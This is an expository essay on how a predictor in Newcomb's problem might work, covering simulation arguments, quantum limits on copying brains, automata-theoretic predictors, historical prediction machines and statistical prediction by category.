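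|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

In the first two columns, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, as usual. In the last two, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 more. Let w be the probability that you are the simulation. The expected causal gain from taking one box is then

1,000,000 × w − 1,000 × (1 − w).

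You can't tell whether you are the one real participant or the one simulation, so Neal sets w at 1/2. The gain from taking one box is then $499,500, so causal decision theory recommends it. This doesn't require a choice to affect the past, because the simulation chooses before the predictor fills the box.

Evidential decision theory also recommends one box, with an advantage of $999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, this is about twice the causal figure, which includes only the effect of your own choice. The evidential figure also includes the evidence your choice gives that your counterpart will choose the same way.

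The expression above is positive whenever w exceeds 1/1,001, so the argument works even for a participant who has considerable doubts about functionalism. If he thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the simulation is conscious, he might put w at about 0.005, and taking one box would still gain him about $4,000. But if he is certain that a simulation would have no experiences, he knows that he is real, and under causal decision theory he should take both boxes.

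The argument also assumes that the simulation cares what the real participant gets. The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off soon after it chooses, so it can't spend the money. A selfish simulation therefore gains nothing from either choice, so a selfish participant should decide as if he were real, and causal decision theory again recommends taking two boxes. Neal finds such selfishness hard to make sense of, because the simulation thinks almost exactly as the real participant does. A person who cared nothing for someone so similar might as well stop caring about his own future self. Neal's earlier paper gives a simpler case, in which the participant plans to give the money to charity and wants the charity to have the million whether he is real or not.

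Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box and would always want you to take both. Neal replies that if you are the simulation, the friend may not exist. If the predictor has simulated the friend too, a friend who understands the situation will advise you to take one box.

One could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem. The participant is told that the predictor has already filled the boxes, which is false if he is the simulation. The predictor could avoid the falsehood by announcing, "Either I have filled the boxes or I am simulating you to find out how to fill them." But then the participant no longer knows that his choice comes too late to affect the money, and the usual argument for two-boxing depends on his knowing this. Neal accepts that someone might reject the case for this reason, but thinks that person should also conclude that Newcomb's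 problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

Either way, Neal thinks one-boxers lose one of their best examples, because one-boxing is most tempting when the predictor is almost never wrong, and in that case causal decision theory recommends it too. When the predictor is less accurate and relies on statistics about groups, he recommends taking both boxes.

A predictor can use an excellent simulation and still make many mistakes, so accuracy doesn't really separate simulation from statistical prediction. In 2006 Neal imagined a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly after the simulation has finished. If the assistant does the opposite of what the simulation indicated 30 percent of the time, the chance of a full box rises from 0.3 to 0.7 when the simulation takes one box. That increase is worth $400,000 to the real participant, so with w at 1/2 the causal gain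 from taking one box is $199,500. A statistical predictor that is also 70 percent accurate gives the causal decision theorist no reason to take one box.

A predictor might also run several simulations and predict the majority choice. Neal calculates that, with three simulations, a participant does best by randomizing very slightly, which earns an extra eight cents on average.

### Could the predictor read a single bit?

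The predictor needs only one bit, and one of Aaronson's readers suggested that it might get this bit by modelling a small part of the brain, leaving out the participant's inner feelings. Aaronson replied that the choice can depend on whatever feelings or memories the participant likes. Another reader doubted this, since people have limited computing power and can't base a choice on just anything. Aaronson then refined his claim to say that the predictor must be able to predict anything the choice might be sensitive to, and that this would create another instance of the participant, at least at the moment of choosing.

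The predictor needs only one bit, but that doesn't by itself make the bit easier to compute. Whether a program ever stops is also one bit, and no program can always work it out. A scanner can't simply read off the participant's choice if the participant hasn't decided yet. The recordings of Soon's and Maoz's subjects contained information about a choice that was at most seconds away.

But Aaronson's argument is about what a participant could do, and many participants will do something simpler. A philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years is unlikely to decide by counting letters. The first reader made a similar point by imagining that Aaronson's solution became famous. The predictor could then check whether a participant knew the solution and accepted it. It would forecast one-boxing for nearly everyone, and people could safely take both boxes.

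Participants like Aaronson's daydreamer still limit the accuracy of such a shortcut. Suppose the predictor is always right about settled participants and right half the time about daydreamers. If 1 percent of participants are daydreamers, its accuracy is 99.5 percent. For it to reach 99.99 percent, no more than one participant in 5,000 can be a daydreamer. An organiser could achieve this by choosing participants with firm opinions, but Neal's version must include people inclined to think carefully, and some of them will change their minds.

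The reply therefore shows that accurate prediction doesn't always require a full simulation. If the predictor models only the few parts of the brain that settle the choice, the model may not have experiences, so a participant who notices his aching back has a reason to think he is real. But he would have to be very sure of the predictor's method before taking both boxes. Neal leaves aside participants who merely suspect that they are simulated, but on the calculation above, a participant should take one box if he thinks the chance that he is the simulation is greater than one in 1,001.

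### Measuring and copying a brain

Computing time is not the main obstacle to simulating a person. Aaronson observes that a predictor needs only a little more computing power than the person it predicts, so he concentrates on whether it can obtain the information it needs. The simulation must still finish before the participant begins to deliberate. Neal notes that a predictor with a slow computer could in theory slow down time for the participant by putting him in a strong gravitational field on the way to the second room, but calls such methods utterly impractical.

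Present technology cannot measure a brain in nearly the necessary detail. In classical physics this would be only a practical difficulty, because a predictor could in principle measure the position and speed of every molecule as precisely as it liked without disturbing the participant. It could then calculate his future from deterministic laws.

Quantum mechanics rules this out. The no-cloning theorem says that no physical process can turn one system in an unknown quantum state into two systems in that state. The simplest case is a qubit, a system that can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination of the two. Suppose a machine copies the two basic states correctly, turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must treat each part of a combination separately. It therefore turns an equal combination of 0 and 1 into an equal combination of 00 and 11. Measuring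 these two qubits always gives the same result for both, whereas two copies of the original would be independent and give different results half the time, so the machine has failed to copy the qubit.

Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because the measurement gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information. The theorem does allow quantum teleportation, which transfers an unknown state to another place. Aaronson stresses that this necessarily destroys the original, so if a predictor teleported the participant's exact state into its laboratory, the original participant would no longer be there to make the choice.

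These limits matter only if a person's choices depend on such fine detail. Aaronson doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer, because delicate quantum states would quickly break down in such a warm, wet environment. He considers the evidence overwhelming that the brain stores and processes information classically at the scale neuroscientists mostly study. A predictor might therefore need only the connections between neurons and the neurons' approximate activity, which it could measure without copying any quantum state.

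However, small events can have large effects. Aaronson describes how a single photon might cause neurons to fire. An electron in the brain absorbs the photon, which slightly changes the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the channels that help determine whether a neuron fires. The channel opens, the neuron fires, and other neurons fire in response. Whether such events ever change a decision is an open question. Aaronson quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that nobody knows how much of the randomness in neurons comes from quantum effects and how much from ordinary molecular motion.

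Small errors in the predictor's simulation have time to grow during a long deliberation. Suppose, for illustration, that any error doubles every second. An initial error of one part in a billion would become as large as the thing being measured after 30 seconds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only ten seconds. To follow ten minutes of thought, the predictor would need an initial error smaller than one part in 10¹⁸⁰. Real brains may correct many such errors, and a person with a firm opinion may reach the same conclusion whichever neurons fire along the way. But even a good model of a wavering participant could fail to predict his choice.

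Neal guesses that one could in principle create a conscious simulation quite similar to the participant, but that for some participants the simulation would have a significant chance of choosing differently. He assumes near-perfect simulation to ask what would be rational, though he thinks the difficulties of achieving it are almost certainly insurmountable. Aaronson thinks known physics is compatible both with brains that a predictor could copy well enough and with brains that it could not, and that we don't yet know which kind we have.

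### Why a digital program is easier to copy

A program on an ordinary digital computer doesn't present these difficulties. Although the hardware also obeys quantum mechanics, Neal points out that engineers design digital computers so that their states can be duplicated. Each bit is 0 or 1, and the circuits treat a range of voltages as the same value. A predictor can therefore read a bit without changing it, and a slight error in the voltage disappears at the next step instead of growing.

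If the program deliberates in an artificial environment with no outside input, the predictor can copy the environment too. It can then run both copies on a faster computer and get a perfect forecast before the original starts to deliberate.

Neal treats this as a different problem from the standard one about human beings, and he doesn't assume that the right choice is the same. If the program is conscious, it is unclear whether two identical runs produce two conscious beings or one. If they produce two, each can wonder whether it is the copy, as the human participant did. If they produce one, it is hard to say what w, the probability of being the simulation, would mean. Neal asks whether someone who counts two beings should also count two when a single computer performs every operation twice to guard against hardware faults. Someone who counts one has to say whether a barely perceptible difference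 in the colours of the two environments would make it two.

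## Predictors weaker than a pushdown automaton

A predictor that runs a copy of a program needs at least as much memory as the program. But some agents, including many people, behave so regularly that a much simpler machine can predict them.

### One agent and one choice

When one agent faces the boxes once, either a device that always outputs "one box" or one that always outputs "two boxes" predicts the agent's choice correctly, but the difficulty is knowing which device to use.

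A finite automaton can also correctly predict every agent on a finite list. It could contain a table of a million programs with the correct forecast next to each. Such an automaton exists even if nobody can work out what some of the programs will do. But building it requires finding the million forecasts first, and that may take far more computing power than the automaton has.

Every real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so it is formally a finite automaton with an enormous number of states. A pushdown automaton whose stack can hold only 20 items is also a finite automaton. The classes of machine differ only when the task can grow without limit and the stack or tape can grow with it.

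### An agent that retraces its choices

Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, and the predictor sees each choice before predicting the next. The agent makes its first n choices by tossing a fair coin. Then a bell rings, and the agent repeats those n choices in reverse order.

A pushdown automaton can predict every choice after the bell. Before the bell, it puts each choice on its stack. When the bell rings, the top item is the agent's latest choice, which the agent will repeat first. The automaton forecasts that choice and removes it, leaving the next correct forecast on top. It correctly predicts half the choices before the bell and all of them afterwards, or 75 percent overall.

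A finite automaton with 8 states can store at most 3 bits about the choices made before the bell, because its state is its only record of them. If n is 20, the agent could have made 1,048,576 different sequences of choices. Many of these leave the automaton in the same state, so it makes the same prediction for each of them and can't be right about them all.

The automaton can't even do much better than guessing when n is large. Each of its 8 states gives it one fixed method of guessing the remaining choices. If n is 1,000, each method has slightly less than one chance in 1,000 of getting 550 or more right, so the chance that any of the 8 does is below 1 percent.

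A larger finite automaton could handle n = 20, but it would need at least 1,048,576 states to distinguish all the sequences. Each extra round doubles that number, whereas the pushdown automaton needs only one more item on its stack.

The stack helps because the agent repeats its choices in reverse order. If the agent repeated them in the original order, the first forecast would be at the bottom of the stack, and the automaton would have to discard everything above it to reach it. A Turing machine could go back to the start of its tape and read the choices in order.

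Aaronson remarks that unpredictability seems to depend on the observer, since one observer may perfectly predict a system that another can't. After the bell, this agent looks random to a small finite automaton, but a machine with a stack can predict it completely.

### The best finite-state predictor

In *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992) studied how well finite automata can predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s from its own past. They defined a sequence's finite-state predictability as the lowest share of errors that finite automata can approach in the long run. It is 0 for a perfectly predictable sequence and 1/2 for a totally unpredictable one. If the retracing agent starts again after each reversal, with a larger n every time, its finite-state predictability is 1/2. A pushdown automaton that receives the bells as input errs only a quarter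 of the time.

The best automaton may be different for each agent, so a predictor that doesn't know which agent it faces needs one method that works for all of them. The simplest goal is to do as well as the better of the two constant devices. Forecasting whichever choice the agent has made more often so far, and tossing a coin if the counts are equal, can fall short of this goal. Suppose an agent alternates between two boxes and one box. The counts are equal before every odd round, so the predictor is wrong half the time in those rounds. Before every even round, the agent's latest choice is ahead by one, so the predictor forecasts that choice and is always wrong. Its overall error rate is 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for either constant device.

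Feder and colleagues solve this by having the predictor randomize when the counts are nearly equal and favour the more common choice more strongly as its lead grows. They prove that after N rounds, the predictor's expected error rate exceeds that of the better constant device by at most about 1/√N, which is one percentage point after 10,000 rounds.

Some randomness is necessary, because for any deterministic predictor there is a sequence that contradicts every forecast. But if the predictor is a finite automaton, another automaton with the same number of states can predict that sequence perfectly by always outputting the opposite of the first one's forecast.

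To recognize patterns, the predictor can keep separate counts for each possible sequence of the last k choices. With k = 1, it soon learns that the alternating agent always switches. Feder and colleagues call this a Markov predictor of order k, and prove that such predictors do as well as any finite automaton if k can be as large as necessary. If an automaton has S states, the best order-k predictor's share of errors exceeds the automaton's by at most

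√(ln S / (2(k + 1))).

This guarantee is weak when k is small. For an automaton with 8 states, the predictor must look at the last 103 choices before the formula guarantees a difference of at most 0.1.

A universal predictor must therefore keep increasing k, but slowly enough to learn from each pattern. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices and 1,048,576 of twenty. If the predictor needs to see each sequence 100 times, it needs at least 102,400 rounds for sequences of ten and more than 100 million for sequences of twenty. Feder and colleagues show that k can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. They also obtain a universal predictor from the Lempel–Ziv data compression method, which splits a sequence into phrases. Each phrase is the shortest that hasn't already occurred as a phrase, so 0010101 becomes 0, 01, 010 and 1. As the phrases get longer, the predictor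 takes more of the past into account.

These universal predictors match every finite automaton in the long run, but they aren't finite automata because their memory has to keep growing. Meron and Feder's *Optimal finite state universal coding of individual sequences* studies the harder case in which the universal predictor has only K states and must assign a probability to the next outcome.

Prediction and compression are different problems, even though some predictors are based on compression. Feder and colleagues show that equally compressible sequences can differ in predictability. Suppose one agent takes one box in every odd round and tosses a fair coin to choose in every even round. A second agent tosses a biased coin in every round and takes both boxes if it lands tails, which happens 11 percent of the time, and one box otherwise. Recording either agent's choices takes about half a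 bit per round on average, but the best predictor is wrong about the first agent 25 percent of the time and about the second 11 percent of the time.

### Betting with a stack

Letting the machines bet is another way to measure what a stack adds. Suppose a pushdown automaton has $1 when the bell rings for the retracing agent, and can bet at even odds on each remaining choice. Each round it bets everything on the top item of its stack and doubles its money, so if n is 20, it finishes with $1,048,576.

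An automaton with 8 states can expect to finish with at most $8, however large n is. Any fixed method of placing fair bets on coin tosses finishes with $1 on average. The 8 states give the automaton at most 8 such methods, and their averages add up to at most $8, so it can't average more than $8 even if it always picks the best method.

In *Pushdown Dimension*, Doty and Nichols use bets like these to measure how random an infinite sequence is relative to each class of machine. They tax the gambler by multiplying its money by 2 to the power s − 1 after every round, where s is between 0 and 1. A lower s means a heavier tax. The sequence's dimension is the value of s above which some gambler in the class can still make unlimited money. A dimension of 1 means that no gambler in the class can make unlimited money if it is taxed at all.

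The pushdown automaton bets nothing during the n coin tosses and then doubles its money n times. Over all 2n rounds, the tax multiplies the automaton's money by 2^(2n(s − 1)), leaving 2^(n(2s − 1)) dollars. This amount grows with n only if s is above 1/2.

Doty and Nichols prove that for every fraction d between 0 and 1 there is a sequence whose dimension is d for finite automata and at most d/2 for pushdown automata. Their sequence is deterministic. It lists all strings of a given length in alphabetical order, repeats the list several times, and then repeats all of that in reverse before moving on to longer strings. Short patterns of the same length occur about equally often, so a finite automaton has nothing to exploit.

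A marker takes the place of the bell. For d = 1/2, one could build the strings from the pairs 00 and 01 and use 11 as the marker. Each pair then carries one bit instead of two, which gives a dimension of 1/2 for finite automata. The markers don't help a finite automaton in the long run because they get further and further apart. But reserving a string for the marker rules out d = 1. Doty and Nichols left open whether a sequence that looks completely random to finite automata could have a dimension below 1 for pushdown automata. Nichols had already found such a sequence on which a pushdown gambler makes unlimited money, but too slowly to offset any tax.

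A stack is also enough for winning certain endless games. In *Pushdown processes*, Walukiewicz considers games in which two players take turns choosing the next move of a pushdown automaton. If one player can force a win, a pushdown automaton can play the winning strategy, though it may need to be exponentially larger than the one defining the game. If the game has only finitely many positions, a finite memory is enough. Walukiewicz also cites a game that Wolfgang Thomas defined with a Turing machine, where one player can force a win but no program can play the winning strategy, even with an oracle for the halting problem. The players in these games see every move before they reply, so they don't have to forecast a choice as Newcomb's predictor does.

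### Reading nested code

If the predictor reads source code, a finite automaton can do some useful checks. For example, it can detect whether a program contains the phrase "take both boxes" using only 16 states, one for each possible number of characters matched so far (0 to 15).

Nested code is harder. Suppose a program consists of the words ONE and BOTH, joined by "and" or "or" inside brackets. "(x or y)" means "one box" if at least one part means "one box", and "(x and y)" means "one box" only if both parts do. For example, a program might read

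((ONE and BOTH) or ONE).

A pushdown automaton puts the symbols on its stack until it reaches a closing bracket. It then replaces everything back to the matching opening bracket with the result. Here it replaces "(ONE and BOTH)" with BOTH, which leaves "(BOTH or ONE)", and then replaces that with ONE, so it forecasts "one box".

To process nested brackets, an automaton has to keep track of the unfinished outer part while it works on the inner one. A finite automaton can do this if the nesting has a fixed limit, for example five levels. If the brackets can be arbitrarily deep, a fixed number of states can't record all the unfinished parts. Most programming languages allow such nesting, so the software that reads their code normally uses a stack.

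A predictor needs more than one stack to work out what general code does. A program may store thousands of values and look up any of them later, but a pushdown automaton can reach a buried value only by removing everything above it. A program may also repeat the same instructions a million times, changing its stored values each time, while a pushdown automaton reads the program's text only once. A second stack solves both problems. The machine can then move symbols from one stack to the other to reach any item without losing the rest, so it can do anything a Turing machine can, and the halting problem applies to it too.

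### Machines that predict people

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, both at Bell Laboratories, built machines that played matching pennies against people and tried to match their choices. Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or about 53 percent. A machine that guessed at random would do that well less than once in a billion runs of that length.

Shannon's simpler machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won the round before last, whether he had then switched options, and whether he had won the last round. For each situation, it recorded whether the player had switched or stayed the last two times it arose. If he had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. This takes 16 bits of memory, plus four to record the current situation and the player's last choice,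 so the machine is a finite automaton with about a million states.

The machine beats ordinary players because they don't run its program in their heads, but a player who keeps track of those 16 bits can win three-quarters of the rounds. If he did different things the last two times a situation arose, the machine guesses at random, so he wins half the time whatever he does. If he repeats his most recent choice, the machine will predict that choice the next time the situation arises. He then does the opposite and is certain to win. The machine's record is now mixed again, so he can repeat the process.

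Aaronson's key-press program predicts which of two keys a person will press next and is right about 70 percent of the time. Nick Merrill's online version is a Markov predictor of order five. For each of the 32 possible sequences of the last five keys, it counts how often each key came next. People who try to press keys at random tend to fall into patterns, such as switching too often, and these counts make their next key easier to predict.

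*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger predictor, called Centaur. The researchers made it by training an existing language model with 70 billion parameters on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur reads a description of an experiment and the participant's choices so far, then gives probabilities for the next choice. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in nearly all of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

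Centaur can use much more information than Shannon's machine, including the instructions and what other people did in similar experiments, so it doesn't have to learn about each person only from repeated rounds of one game. But it can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so formally it is still a finite automaton. Its results aren't directly comparable with the 53 or 70 percent above, because the tasks are different and some have more than two options.

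### A program that didn't exist

A predictor that meets each participant only once could look at how he has decided other questions. Neal describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky claimed to use such a predictor. The 40 subjects first answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, then faced a Newcomb problem with 20 points in one box and either 250 points or nothing in the other. The instructions claimed that a new program from MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and that 92 percent of one-boxers had found the 250 points, compared with 17 percent of two-boxers.

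On those figures, one-boxing is worth 230 points and two-boxing 62.5. Sixty-five percent of the subjects took one box and 35 percent took both. But the program was made up. The stakes were also only around a dollar, and the session took only about 40 minutes, so Neal doesn't count this as a real Newcomb problem.

Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky looked for a rule that could predict the choices from the earlier answers, and found a simple one that would have correctly predicted 70 percent of one-boxers and 71 percent of two-boxers. At these stakes, evidential decision theory recommends one box if the two accuracies add up to more than 1.08, and these add up to 1.41, well above that threshold.

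However, Shafir and Tversky chose their rule using the same 40 people on whom they measured its accuracy, so Neal thinks the figures are probably too high. A rule that guesses at random has a 0.8 percent chance of being right about at least 28 of 40 people. With 100 unrelated rules of this kind, the chance that at least one does so well is about 56 percent. Measuring the real accuracy of Shafir and Tversky's rule would require testing it on new people. Neal still thinks their method could plausibly lead to a predictor that is right significantly more than half the time.

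### Neal's prediction by category

Neal proposes a predictor that could exist today. It sorts participants into categories by facts such as age, education or brain volume, and has learned from experience what share of each category takes one box. These facts don't have to influence the choice. Height, for example, may be useful only because it is related to sex.

In his example, 80 percent of people belong to a large group in which 5 percent take one box. The other 20 percent belong to a small group in which 55 percent do. Out of 1,000 participants, this gives:

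| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | 40 | 760 |
| Small group | 110 | 90 |
| Total | 150 | 850 |

The obvious rule is to forecast the majority choice in each group. The predictor then correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3 percent) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4 percent).

To make the accuracies equal, the predictor sometimes has to forecast "one box" for members of the large group too. Let it do so with probability p, while always forecasting "one box" for the small group. The accuracies are equal when

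(110 + 40p) / 150 = 760(1 − p) / 850.

The solution is p = 0.139, which gives an accuracy of 0.770 for both one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal finds that this is the highest equal accuracy any choice of probabilities can give. Under evidential decision theory, one-boxing is then worth $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000.

This predictor classifies 770 of the 1,000 participants correctly. A device that always forecasts "two boxes" would classify 850 correctly, but it would leave every opaque box empty. Neal's predictor is well above the 0.5005 threshold for both kinds of chooser. Once it has the two probabilities, it needs only one bit of information about each participant and a source of random numbers.

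Equal accuracy can even require forecasts that go against the majority. Suppose that 10 percent of people belong to a group in which 40 percent take one box, and that everyone outside the group takes both. The highest equal accuracy is about 94 percent. Because all the one-boxers are in the group, the predictor can reach that accuracy only by forecasting "one box" for about 94 percent of the group, although most of its members take both boxes.

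The hard part is finding out how many people in each group take one box, because people may act differently when the money is real than they say they would. Neal suggests convincing a large sample that they face a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of accuracy R, perhaps by bribing others to pose as earlier participants. The organiser then calculates whether a predictor could achieve that accuracy given the observed choices. If not, the organiser tries again with a new sample and a lower R.

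People may choose differently when the announced accuracy changes, so the organiser needs an R that is still achievable after people hear it. Neal admits that there might be no such value above 0.5005. For example, people told 0.7 might be predictable with an accuracy of only 0.65, people told 0.65 with an accuracy of only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. He sees little reason to expect this, because announcing a lower accuracy may lead more people to take both boxes without making them harder to predict.

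More categories can improve the forecasts but require more data. Four yes-or-no facts give 16 categories, while 20 give more than a million. Estimating the rate directly in each of those would take hundreds of millions of participants. A statistical model that considers the facts only singly and in pairs needs just 231 numbers. Because this model is approximate, Neal suggests using it to sort people into a few bands, such as those with an estimated 10 to 20 percent chance of taking one box. The organiser can then measure the real rate in each band with a new sample.

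### When participants know their category

A participant who knows both his category and the predictor's rule no longer faces Newcomb's problem. If he is in the small group, he knows that the opaque box contains the million, and if he is in the large group, he knows that the probability of this is 0.139. His choice gives him no further evidence about the box's contents, so evidential and causal decision theory agree that he should take both boxes.

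Neal makes this objection to a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which a predictor called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, so she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. She could have worked out beforehand that it was empty, because she knew that nearly all such students take both boxes and that Cassandra had asked nothing else. In effect, both boxes were transparent. The story seems to make fun of her, even though taking both boxes got her $1,000 instead of nothing.

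The problem returns if participants know the rule but not their own group, because a participant's choice is then evidence about his group, and so about the forecast. This is plausible if the groups depend on something like brain volume or a gene. Before choosing, a participant in the 80/20 example thinks there is a 20 percent chance that he is in the small group. If he takes one box, this rises to 110/150, or 73.3 percent, because most one-boxers are in that group. The box is certainly full if he is in the small group, and full with probability 0.139 if he is in the large one. The overall chance that it is full is 0.733 + 0.267 × 0.139, which is 0.770. If he takes both boxes, a similar calculation gives a 0.770 chance that it is empty.

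A participant may also know his category but not how its members tend to choose. Neal calculates what such a participant should believe if there are two categories, the predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7, and the participant initially considers every rate of one-boxing equally likely. If the categories are the same size, he should expect the predictor to be right with probability 0.7, whatever he chooses. If they contain 80 and 20 percent of people, the probability is about 0.72 for a member of the larger category and 0.63 for a member of the smaller. Both are high enough for the two decision theories to disagree. However, the probability can fall as low as 0.29 for someone who takes both boxes and has firmer opinions about how each category chooses.

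Neal considers participants' private knowledge the greatest threat to his scheme. An unusual upbringing, or an argument for taking both boxes that seems new, can make a participant doubt that R applies to him. The predictor can reduce this risk by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that what a participant thinks is unusual about himself is common in his category.
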